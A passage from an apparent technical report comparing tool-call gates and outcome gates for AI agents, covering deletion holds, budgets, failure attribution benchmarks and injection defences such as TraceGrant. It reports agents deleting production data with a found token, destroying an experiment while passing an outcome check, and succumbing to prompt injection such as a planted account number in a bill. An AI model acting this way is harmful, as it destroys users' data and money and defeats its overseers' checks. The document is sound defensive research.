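The thresholds have also needed updating. The original breakers of 1988 used falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12% and 19%. By January 1997, the index had risen so much that higher thresholds of 350 and 550 points were equal to falls of only about 5.4% and 8.5%. The breakers first triggered that October, on a day when the index fell 7.2%. Today's triggers are percentages, and according to the regulator's investor page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the markets recalculate the levels daily. As a company grew, a limit of, say, 50 refunds an hour for its agents would go out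 of date in the same way.

A company could copy this design to limit harm that builds up over many actions, such as a surge in refunds, where stopping halfway avoids much of the loss. It would be useless against a single deletion. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this is why trading firms limit the size of an order before it reaches the exchange.

### Holds on the resource

A circuit breaker stops later actions, whereas a hold postpones $t_{\text{irr}}$. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can release, refuse or defer an effect. It doesn't have to decide when the agent proposes the effect, only before the effect becomes irreversible. By then, later steps may have made the purpose clearer. Nagaraj and Lee count settlement delays and staged commits as prevention rather than monitoring, because these change what the agent can do.

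Where a hold is placed determines which routes to deletion it covers. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost a database volume. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions from the dashboard. Railway had placed the hold on that route rather than on the volume itself.

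After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour hold to volume deletions made through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups. Deletions by shell command, script or dashboard click therefore all leave the same time for recovery, and nobody has to recognise the command. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, which was far too late under the old rule but would have been well within the 48 hours now allowed.

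The 48-hour hold protects the data but doesn't keep the service running. According to an automated reply in the forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the volume is effectively frozen during the hold. Railway emails the workspace's administrators a link that cancels the deletion and restores the volume. PocketOS would still have gone offline, but probably for minutes or hours instead of more than a day.

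Somebody also has to notice the deletion before the hold ends. A 48-hour hold that starts at 17:00 on a Friday ends at 17:00 on Sunday, 16 hours before the office opens on Monday. Somebody would notice an outage sooner, but might not notice the loss of a rarely used archive. Other systems allow even less time. Lenovo's *Protection against accidental volume deletion* gives a default of at least 12 hours for one of its storage products, which may not cover a single night.

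Longer holds use more storage because the deleted data still takes up space. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user complains that a deleted volume still counts towards the storage limit and prevents a new deployment, and asks for a way to force the deletion. If the agent could force deletions with the same token, the hold would no longer protect against the agent.

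A hold on deleting a volume doesn't cover a command that empties the database inside it, because the volume itself stays in place. A hold on a document doesn't help once an outsider has read it, so a hold meant to prevent leaks has to apply before the message is sent.

### Early indicators

If the real outcome takes weeks to appear and nothing can hold it back, a gate can check for an earlier indicator. Plant operators do this when they rely on an alarm that sounds below the dangerous temperature. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, advises setting alarm levels so that operators have time to respond before conditions get worse. A rising temperature is a good early indicator because a vessel can't overheat without it.

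Indicators of an agent's mistakes rarely have such a close link to the harm. The airline might count how many customers ask a human employee the same question within an hour of asking the agent. The count could reveal confusing answers quickly, but a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask again.

Suppose the indicator responds after one hour instead of 72 but reveals only 60% of the faults that the complaints would eventually reveal. At 120 actions an hour, the average exposure per fault is

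$$0.6 \times 120 + 0.4 \times 8{,}640 = 3{,}528.$$

Almost all of this comes from the faults the indicator misses. Making the indicator respond within a minute would lower the average only to about 3,457, while raising the share of faults it reveals to 90% would lower the average to 972. Once an indicator is reasonably fast, improving its validity helps much more than making it faster.

In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, a monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations but doesn't record their targets. If the agent stops deleting things in a scratch area and starts deleting the same number in the main version of the program, the count stays the same. Adding more monitors that don't record targets won't help. Even for changes that monitors can detect, shared errors limit the benefit of adding more. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors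 reduces the variance of the noise by 40%, and averaging more can never reduce it by more than 50%.

Task success is an especially tempting indicator because it is available immediately. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a directory to free disk space and then passed its outcome check, although the directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The check covered the outcome the user had asked for but not the loss of the experiment, which mattered more.

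An indicator can also depend on something unrelated to harm, like the agent's speed. Modgil tested an alarm based on a score that rises with signs of trouble, such as errors, and fades with a half-life of 150 seconds. When he replayed 20 recorded coding runs with one second between actions, the score crossed the alarm threshold in every run and stayed above it. With 150 seconds or more between the same actions, it never crossed the threshold. A score that faded per action rather than per second gave the same alarms at every speed. But none of the alarms he tested matched the moments when human annotators would have stepped in.

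To find out how much an indicator misses, a developer has to keep collecting the slow outcome and compare the two. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) does this by using a user's later feedback to locate the decision it concerns. It then tests whether a monitor can pick out that decision from only the events before the feedback. A company could run the same test on old complaints, but it would cover only harms that somebody eventually complained about.

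## Tracing an outcome to the action and agent that caused it

A complaint or an alarm can reveal harm without revealing which agent to stop. How much information about the cause a gate needs depends on what it does next. Discarding a staged action requires only confirming that the changes in the private copy came from that action. A company could also halt all its agents without identifying which one caused trouble, as a circuit breaker halts a whole market, but it would lose a lot of work. It has to identify the cause to halt only the responsible agent, to decide which change to reverse, or to decide whose budget a loss counts against.

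Good records can show who made each change. They don't settle who caused an outcome that took several changes.

### A spending limit crossed by three buyers

Suppose two agents and an employee share an advertising account with a $1,000 daily limit, and a monitor reads the ledger once an hour. On both days below, all the purchases happen between two consecutive readings.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
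| Purchases, in order | Agent A $500, employee $300, agent B $400 | Employee $300, agent A $800, agent B $800 |
| Amount over the limit | $200 | $900 |
| Cause by the last action | Agent B | Agent B |
| Cause by "would it have happened otherwise?" | All three | Nobody |
| Shares of the overspend | $67 each | $383 for each agent, $133 for the employee |

The simplest rule picks the last action before the alarm. On Monday it picks agent B's purchase only because that purchase came last, so an agent that shops early would rarely be picked. On Tuesday it picks agent B again, although agent A had already crossed the limit.

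The second rule asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the action. On Monday, removing any one purchase keeps the total within the limit, so all three count as causes. If the company attributed the full overspend to each purchase, it would record $600 for a $200 overspend. On Tuesday, the total stays above $1,000 whichever purchase is removed, because either agent's purchase is enough to exceed the limit when added to the employee's $300. No purchase therefore counts as a cause, even though the overspend is larger. More careful definitions of causation, like the one Beckers and colleagues use for harm, avoid this result by holding some facts fixed.

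The third rule divides the total into shares, usually with the Shapley value from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the overspend if only the buyers in group $S$ had bought anything. The share of buyer $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}) - v(B_\pi(i))\big],$$

where $\pi$ runs through every order in which the $n$ buyers could have acted and $B_\pi(i)$ is the group that comes before $i$ in that order. The share is therefore the amount that $i$ adds to the overspend, averaged over all orders. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) gives the reasons for considering this fair: equal contributors get equal shares, those who make no difference get nothing, and the shares add up to the total.

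These shares can still look odd. On Monday, the employee gets the same share as agent A, which spent $200 more, because the overspend needed all three purchases. On Tuesday, the employee's share is 15% of the overspend, but that share rises to a third if $v$ records only whether the limit was crossed, since any two of the purchases are enough to cross it. Shares also leave out what each buyer was able to do, which *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats as part of responsibility. If only agent B could see the account's running total, many people would hold it more responsible than its share suggests.

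None of these rules determines which agent to halt, because that depends on what the agents will do next. For example, an agent responsible for a small share of Monday's overspend may be stuck in a loop that buys the same advertisement every minute.

### Testing the rules on planted losses

In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) tested several attribution rules on 545 simulated payment cases with known causes. In a typical loss, the message that a payment has settled goes missing, the agent closes the case, and the customer pays for goods that never arrive. Faulty messages caused the loss in 365 cases, and the agent's decisions caused it in the other 180.

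| Method | One faulty message | Two faults, both needed | Two faults, each sufficient | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Change the agent's actions one at a time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Repair faults one at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The method that varies only the agent's actions can't identify a lost message as the cause, because its model doesn't include messages. It attributed $114,383 of losses to the agent when faulty messages had caused them. A method that used Shapley values also scored 100% throughout.

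The perfect scores depend on favourable conditions. The "agents" were fixed programs, not language models, so Sharma could replay each case exactly with one message restored. Even the best method may not find a single cause. On Tuesday, for example, removing any two of the three purchases would have kept the account within its limit.

Replaying a language model agent can produce a different outcome by chance alone. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reruns the agent many times from a given step and measures how the failure rate changes. Rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear to have caused the failure. To avoid this, the method selects the latest step at which a new decision still measurably changes the failure rate. Replaying requires an environment that can be reset, which rules out real customers and real payments.

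### The Who&When benchmark

Most research on attribution is about the narrower problem of finding the mistake in the log of a failed task. The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs from teams of language-model agents that got a task wrong. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and discussed the cases over several rounds until they agreed. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. This is the second rule from the shared account with a tie-break added. The experts applied it by judgement, without rerunning the agents.

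The benchmark came with three methods for finding the mistake with a language model. In "all at once", the model gets the whole log. In "step by step", it gets the log one more step at a time and judges after each step whether the mistake has happened yet. In "binary search", it picks the half of the log it judges to contain the mistake, then repeats the process on that half.

The table shows how often each method was right. The short logs come from 126 runs by automatically assembled teams. The long logs, which have up to 130 steps, come from 58 runs by a hand-designed team. The first five rows are from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026). The last three are from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), who only prompted newer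 models.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| Step by step | 28.3% | 17.8% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| EMFA, with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
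| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

On the short logs, all three original methods were worse than a random guess at finding the step. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, does much better. It identifies which earlier steps each step took information from, traces the wrong answer back through them, and also looks for loops in which the agents made no progress. It then uses the model to assess whether correcting each of up to four candidate steps would have made the task succeed.

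Newer models reach about the same accuracy without any of this. The comparison is rough, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with only 63 short and 28 long logs. One long log changes the score on long logs by 3.6 points, so the differences there among the three newest models mean little. Even the best of them misses the step in almost half of the short logs and about 60% of the long ones.

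### Information that the model doesn't use in its answer

Zheng and colleagues examined whether models fail because they can't find the mistake or because they don't report it. They used linear probes to test seven small open models with up to seven billion parameters. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained the probes on labelled logs to recognise the decisive step.

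For Qwen 7B on the short logs, the best prompt found the step in 14.3% of cases and the probe in 47.6%. The probes beat the best prompt for all seven models, on both kinds of log. The researchers then tried "grafting". They identified attention heads (small components that select which text the model draws on) that tended to focus on the decisive step, and fed the step those heads selected into other heads that shape the answer. With grafting, Qwen 7B found the step in 30.2% of cases. Grafting also beat the best prompt for every model.

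The probe results are weaker evidence than they seem that these models encode the answer. The probes were trained on the benchmark's own labels, which the prompted models never saw, so the probes may have partly learned where mistakes tend to occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends subtracting the accuracy of the best rule that uses only position, such as "always the last step", from a method's accuracy. Zheng and colleagues compared their probes only with prompts. They also doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, but in their results no small model exceeded 24% on the short logs with any prompt, while the five large recent models scored 43 to 52%.

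### High scores and disputed labels

Methods score much higher on errors that researchers planted. *Who&When Pro* provides 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the words in each step, and it found the exact step with the error in 90.9% of the text-only runs. On natural failures from two other benchmarks, the same method found the step in 27.1% and 37.5% of runs. Even on planted errors, its overall accuracy fell to 49.0% for agent systems it hadn't trained on, about the same as always choosing the last step (49.4%).

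Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that, in one of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, the injection leaves all later steps without written reasoning. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore matches the label 99.7% of the time and requires no understanding of the task. Models trained on those labels scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on them, lost at most nine points.

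For natural failures, it isn't clear that there is one right answer about which steps were at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. Some of the disagreement came from the experts' different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task.

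Benchmarks also use different rules to assign a failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under Who&When's definition, the failure lies in the first agent's step, because correcting that step would have saved the task. TraceElephant, a benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), assigns the failure to the checker, because the mistake could still have been corrected until then. A company that wants to repair its system might prefer TraceElephant's rule, but a gate that has to stop false facts from spreading might need Who&When's.

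None of this tests attribution in a case like the shared account. Each Who&When log is a single record of every step in a failed task, with one agent acting at a time. The shared account has two separate agent logs, neither of which includes the employee's purchase, and both agents may have completed their tasks perfectly. Every Who&When log also has a responsible agent, so the benchmark can't measure how often a method would identify an agent as the cause when the real cause was a lost message or a person.

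### Recording who changed what

Companies can avoid much of this guesswork by recording the origin of each change when it happens. They can start by giving every agent its own credentials. But credentials identify an agent only if it can't get hold of anyone else's, so this alone wouldn't have been enough at PocketOS, where the agent used a token it had found.

A credential identifies the agent but not the particular action. Identifying the action requires an execution identifier, a unique label attached to every change that one execution makes. In EffectMatch's PostgreSQL version, Zhang and colleagues had the database write an audit record with this identifier for each change. If the agent's command sets off a trigger, the trigger's changes get the same identifier, so the unapproved notification counts as a result of the invoice update. Work that runs later counts as part of the original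 execution only if it carries the matching identifiers. If the records can't tie a change to an execution, the verdict is indeterminate.

Isolated transactions keep each agent's changes separate until they commit. If the advertising account had allowed only one purchase at a time and had checked the total before each commit, it would have refused agent B's purchase on Monday, and nobody would have had to assign a cause afterwards. But the gate would in effect have applied the last-action rule, since it would have refused agent B's purchase because it came last.

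The company could instead divide the limit in advance, with $400 for each agent and $200 for the employee. Each buyer would then be responsible only for its own spending. On Monday, this would block agent A's $500 and the employee's $300 and leave $600 of the limit unused, so dividing the limit makes responsibility clearer but prevents some harmless purchases.

Identifiers show which agent made a change but not why. If agent A writes a wrong price into a shared document and agent B makes a purchase relying on that price, the purchase carries agent B's identifier. To trace the purchase back to agent A's error, the company needs records of what each agent read. In TraceElephant, logs that included the agents' inputs and details of the system's setup raised one method's accuracy at finding the step that caused a failure from 17% to 30%, and at finding the responsible agent from 54% to 66%. Letting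 the method rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy only to 33%. Chen, Wang and their co-authors also estimate that at least 21% of Who&When's failures can't be reliably attributed from its logs, which contain only the agents' outputs.

### Causes outside the controlled system

These records cover only what the company controls. An outside service may show its current state but not who changed it, as in EffectMatch's GitHub test, and a company can't attach its identifiers to another company's agents.

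Tracing also breaks down when a person's decision comes between the agent's action and the outcome. If an employee reads an agent's summary and then cancels a contract, the contract system records only that the employee cancelled it. The summary may have been decisive, or the employee may have planned to cancel anyway, and no log of the agent's actions can show which. The same problem arises when a customer leaves after getting contradictory answers from two agents, or when a supplier raises prices after learning something from an agent's email.

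For effects like these, a company can sometimes measure the average effect. It could randomly assign some customers to an agent and others to human staff, then compare how many leave. If 6% leave in the first group and 4% in the second, and the groups are large enough, the agent probably accounts for about a third of the departures in its group. The company can't tell from this comparison which customers those were, or which of the agent's messages made them leave.

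## Tool-call gates and outcome gates compared

Good records help a company find out afterwards which agent caused a change, but preventing the change requires a gate that acts before it happens. The information needed at the gate depends on whether its rules describe tool calls or states. Zhu and Wang's example of a failed release is about the smallest case in which the two kinds of rule lead to different decisions.

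### Two histories that end in the same call

In that example, the agent may select an unreviewed build of a program and may route production traffic to the selected build, but it must not do both without a review in between. Let $u$ be true if the selected build is unreviewed, and $p$ if production traffic goes to it. The forbidden state is $u \wedge p$. Compare two histories:

- Safe: select the unreviewed build, record a review, route production traffic
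- Forbidden: select the unreviewed build, route production traffic

The last call is the same in both cases, so a gate whose only input is that call and a fixed list of allowed calls has to treat both cases the same way. A longer list or a better classifier doesn't help, because the input doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes them.

The gate can get that fact by recording earlier calls or by looking up the current state. A rule based on earlier calls, such as one that blocks routing after the selection of an unreviewed build, covers only that order of calls. It misses the case where production traffic already goes to the selected build, because the selection is then the harmful call and no routing call follows it. It also misses a selection that a colleague made by hand, because the agent's history doesn't include it. A rule against $u \wedge p$ covers all of these cases, provided the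 gate can read both variables before the change takes effect.

### Six controls on 48 workflows

Zhu and Wang tested this on 48 workflows from software, data, administration and infrastructure. Each workflow had a benign version and a "drifted" one, in which the agent's plan departs from the approved task. Both versions had the same starting state, tools and contract. The contract is a structured, user-approved statement of the permitted sequences, forbidden states and available resources.

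All six controls let all 48 benign workflows finish. The table shows what happened to the drifted ones.

| Control | Stopped in time | Reached a forbidden state | Completed another violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed actions, no memory | 4 | 33 | 11 |
| List of actions and resources for the current goal | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Check of each step's declared purpose | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Check of the final state | 4 | 33, all detected after commit | 11 |
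| History-aware check of the whole plan | 37 | 0 | 11 |
| Full mechanism | 48 | 0 | 0 |

The history-aware check had the steps taken so far, the rest of the plan, the effect of every operation and the list of forbidden states. Before anything ran, it used these to work out every state the plan could reach. It was therefore an outcome gate with an exact world model. The final-state check looked for the same forbidden states and found all 33, but only after the changes were committed. The gap between the two controls therefore comes from timing, and staging the changes could have closed much of it.

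The 11 violations that the history-aware check missed are a problem for outcome gates in general. In five, the plan claimed more resources than the task allowed. In another five, the agent relied on an authorisation that a later change had made out of date. In the last one, it combined subtasks without the required evidence that they fitted together. In all 11, the agent lacked the authority to act but reached no forbidden state, so a rule about states alone can't catch them.

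The full mechanism requires permission for each change of plan. An agent that wants to add, replace or delegate a subgoal must submit the steps that could follow, and a checker accepts the change only if every possible continuation stays within the contract. The mechanism then checks each effect again just before commit. In 38 of the drifted workflows, it rejected the new plan before any protected step had run. In five it stopped a step that was out of order, and in five it suspended the task until someone renewed the authorisation.

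These scores come from a small, controlled test in which every operation had a known, fixed effect and no language model did the planning. Zhu and Wang wrote the drifted cases themselves, and the 48 workflows have only 25 distinct structures. The benign workflows fitted their contracts by design, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the gate would raise none with a live agent. The weaker controls lacked certain information by definition, so they were bound to miss some cases. The guarantee holds only if the contract is right and every effect passes through the gate.

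The checker also limits how large parallel subtasks can be, because it enumerates every order in which their steps could run and accepts at most 256 sequences. Two subtasks of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, which is under the limit, but two of six steps each can interleave in 924 ways, so the checker would block them unless the plan fixed part of the order.

### Coverage, knowledge, errors and cost

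| | Tool-call gate | Outcome gate |
|---|---|---|
| Routes covered | Those its rules describe | All routes inside the observation boundary, if the gate can predict or inspect the result |
| Knowledge required | Which calls are dangerous, and in what context | A definition of the outcome, plus a forecast, a staged result or a record of the change |
| False alarms | Harmless calls that resemble harmful ones | Wrong forecasts, and harmless changes that nobody listed |
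| Computing cost | Almost none for fixed rules, more if a model reviews each call | Small for a lookup or a database transaction, large for forecasts |
| Time of the decision | Before the call | Before the call, before commit or afterwards, depending on the method |
| Audit | The log shows the request and the rule that applied | The log can show the change itself, but a model's forecast is hard to verify |

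Incomplete coverage matters more when agents look for other routes, and Chen and Lin found that most deny lists leave some open. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *AGATE* that after one deployment restricted command execution, the number of attack sequences that succeeded through a reading tool rose from three to eight. This may mean that attacks moved to the reading tool, but they didn't match the same attacks before and after, so the shift might not be real.

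Both kinds of gate can lack information about what the user wanted. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) applied one set of airline rules to recorded runs of two models. The rules fired in 24 of 100 runs by the larger model, and all 24 of those runs left the database in the wrong state. They fired in only 7 of 200 runs by the smaller model, which mostly made calls that the rules allowed but with the wrong flight, payment or passenger details. The database doesn't record which flight the customer wanted, so an outcome gate would need an independent statement of the intended booking to catch such a mistake.

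Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, found a similar gap with vague requests, such as one to cancel the user's stale jobs within a range of ticket numbers. They compared an agent working alone with three gated designs. In two, a second model approved or refused the agent's commands, and in the third it wrote the commands. The second model could not see the environment in any of them. Of the runs that changed anything, 40 to 49% changed a wrong target, with or without a gate. Telling the model that wrote the commands to decline when unsure made no difference. These mistakes were unintentional, and a gate that looked up each job's owner could probably have caught some of them.

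False alarms are easy to overlook when a study reports only violations. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy into rules for tool calls. With a Llama model as the agent, the gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 86.9% to 7.1%. But only 28 state-changing calls went through in 250 runs, and the gate refused another 250. Of the 28 that went through, 26 followed the policy, compared with 54 without the gate.

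In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a guardrail built on Qwen3.5-27B blocked every forbidden effect but rejected some lawful requests in every repetition. The paper recommends choosing a set of lawful requests in advance, such as routine refunds, and rejecting any guardrail change that blocks one of them. The same test would work equally well for outcome gates.

Refusing a whole command can also block legitimate work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had the agent add a harmless but unrequested job to the user's task. The real task was completed in 16 of 30 runs when a reviewer could only approve or refuse each command, and in 27 of 30 when the second model could carry out just the authorised part.

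Tool-call gates are fast when they apply fixed rules, but slower when they rely on a model. In the tests with vague requests, the agent alone took a median of about 25 seconds per run. Having a model review each command raised this to between 74 and 105 seconds, and having that model write the commands raised it to 210. Forecasting outcomes can be similarly slow. Zhu and Wang's full mechanism took less than a tenth of a millisecond for a typical decision because someone had already written down the effect of every operation.

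Fixed rules are also the easiest to audit. A separately written program rebuilt all 96 of Zhu and Wang's cases from the gate's records and rejected all 2,692 records they had deliberately altered. But a complete log of calls can still miss an outcome. In one deployment that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues examined, an effect appeared about 25 seconds after the tool call finished, and the log contained no entry for it.

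### The four outcomes again

The four outcomes from the discussion of definitions differ in which gate can work on them.

| Outcome | Tool-call gate | Outcome gate |
|---|---|---|
| Production data deleted | Works if only a few tools can delete data and each has a rule. A shell leaves too many routes open. | Works at the storage service, which can look up what a volume serves, require a recent copy and delay the deletion. |
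| Daily spending over a limit | Works only with a running total that covers every buyer. A cap on each purchase doesn't limit the sum. | Works at the payment provider, which knows the new total before it approves a charge. |
| Confidential document readable by outsiders | Can block public links and outside recipients, but misses a summary sent through a permitted channel. | Can check the access list before a change, but can't determine what an outsider learns from a reworded answer. |
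| Customers misled | Can hold every message about prices or refunds, which delays many correct answers. | Can compare stated prices with the database. The rest becomes known only by asking customers later. |

For deletion and spending, an outcome gate is clearly the better main defence, because the system that controls the resource also holds the facts that define the outcome. No system records what outsiders have learned or what customers believe, so for leaks and misleading answers a company has to rely on rules about messages, with people reviewing the most sensitive ones.

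AGATE uses such rules against leaks, comparing outgoing text with the files the agent has read. This can catch copied passages, but rewriting or translating the text can defeat the comparison, and ordinary work often looks like a leak. AGATE denied at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attribute five of the eight denials to legitimate reuse of a file's content. They didn't measure how many of the tasks failed as a result.

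### Combining the two

A company can use both kinds of gate. Tool-call gates suit a short list of named tools that take actions nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or emailing an outsider. Because a later check would come too late, the approval has to cover the exact request. In AGATE, an approval applies only to the arguments the person saw, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes and allows three uses, though a single use would be safer for a payment.

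When an agent can reach the same resource by many routes, the check belongs at the resource. It has to confirm that the requested change was made and that nothing else changed. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests these two conditions separately.

Budgets cover harm that builds up over several calls. Let $S$ be the amount already spent, $R$ the amount reserved for calls still in progress, $m$ the most that the new call could cost, and $B$ the limit. The gate allows the call only if

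$$S + R + m \le B.$$

The gate reserves $m$ before the call and replaces it with the actual cost afterwards. A gate that only adds up past costs can stop later calls but not the one that crosses the limit. The cost breaker in *Persistent Billable State* (2026) works this way.

The reservation must also be visible to every agent at once. Suppose the limit is $1,000 and the agents have spent $700. If two agents read that total at the same moment and each spends $200, the total reaches $1,100 even though both checks passed. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets for model use. In a test of this kind of race, uncoordinated agents exceeded the limit in all 30 runs, while agents using a counter that only one of them could update at a time never exceeded it.

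Another solution is to divide the budget. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that delegates work gives the helper an allowance deducted from its own budget. AGATE instead limits each permission separately, so ten permissions of $100 could still add up to $1,000.

Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times what a call really costs, so an agent near its limit may be refused a call it could afford. Exact token counting removes almost all of the excess but adds about one to two seconds per call. The method also can't guarantee that spending stays within the limit for models that bill for hidden reasoning tokens, because the request doesn't cap them.

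When the gate can't tell whether an action took effect, *Agent libOS* (2026) charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement. That protects the budget, but the action may still have happened. For payments and deletions, the gate should also hold every dependent step, as EffectMatch does. AGATE holds a request when the authority for it is unclear or when the request repeats an earlier effect. If nobody is available to approve the request, AGATE refuses it and saves it for later review. Staff must clear such holds, and an agent that keeps sending ambiguous requests can halt its own work.

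*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that combines most of these parts. A language model turns the user's request into a contract, which lists permitted effects, required steps, allowed sources for each important argument and limits on the number of calls. Fixed code checks every call against the contract and, after the call, compares the tool's actual result with what it had authorised. The researchers also ran two tool-call gates, Progent and AgentSpec, with the same agent model.

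| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded, ASB | Tasks completed under attack, ASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 73.1% | 85.0% | 42.0% |
| Progent | 1.5% | 60.6% | 4.0% | 68.5% |
| AgentSpec | 2.5% | 53.3% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| TraceGrant | 0% | 77.3% | 0% | 83.0% |

The zero on ASB is less impressive because attacks there work by adding a malicious tool, and TraceGrant fixed its list of tools before the malicious ones appeared. On AgentDojo, removing the check of results left the attack success rate at zero, so the check wasn't needed to stop the attacks. But it helped when tools failed. In a test with injected faults, the full system accepted no false claims that a task was complete, while the version without the check accepted 58.2%.

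TraceGrant took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as an unprotected agent. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded in two of 100 cases. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had put a different account number in the file. The contract allowed the agent to take the account number from the bill, so the payment went through. The check of the result then correctly confirmed that the payment matched the authorisation. An outcome gate could catch this only if it had the right account number from an independent source.

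### Does the distinction collapse?

One objection is that an outcome gate is only a tool-call gate with a richer description of the call. The airline gates Reddy and colleagues built seem to support this. They intercept a tool call, but they read the database and evaluate the change the call would make.

The objection is formally correct for checks before execution, because every predictive outcome gate is also a tool-call gate. The context $k$ in a tool-call gate's rule $g(c, k)$ can contain anything, including the current state and a world model. With both in $k$, the rule "block the call if the forecast risk exceeds $\varepsilon$" has the form $g(c, k)$.

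But the reverse isn't true, because an outcome gate has to meet an extra condition. For any two calls $c$ and $c'$ in the same state $s$ and context,

$$P(\cdot \mid s, c) = P(\cdot \mid s, c') \;\Rightarrow\; g(c, k) = g(c', k).$$

Calls with the same effects must get the same verdict, whatever their names or wording. A deny list that blocks one deletion command and misses another fails this condition, however much context it has. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues set a similar goal, "decomposition invariance", for whole sequences of actions, but haven't shown that AGATE achieves it.

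Developers can test for this condition by making the same change in two ways and comparing the verdicts. The airline's cancellation gate is attached to the cancellation tool. If a developer added a general tool for editing reservations, an agent could use it to cancel a booking without triggering the gate. The cancellation gate is therefore a tool-call gate that reads the state. The same rule enforced inside the database would cover both tools.

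The objection fails for gates that inspect a staged result, because the evidence they use doesn't exist when the agent makes the call. The paired cases in the EffectMatch tests, for example, differed only in what the database did once the command ran. A description that included every trigger and its current behaviour could in theory tell the cases apart, but working out what the triggers would do would amount to running the command.

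When a developer gives an agent a new tool, a tool-call gate needs a new rule for that tool or has to block it. A gate at the resource needs no change as long as the tool can reach the resource only through that gate.
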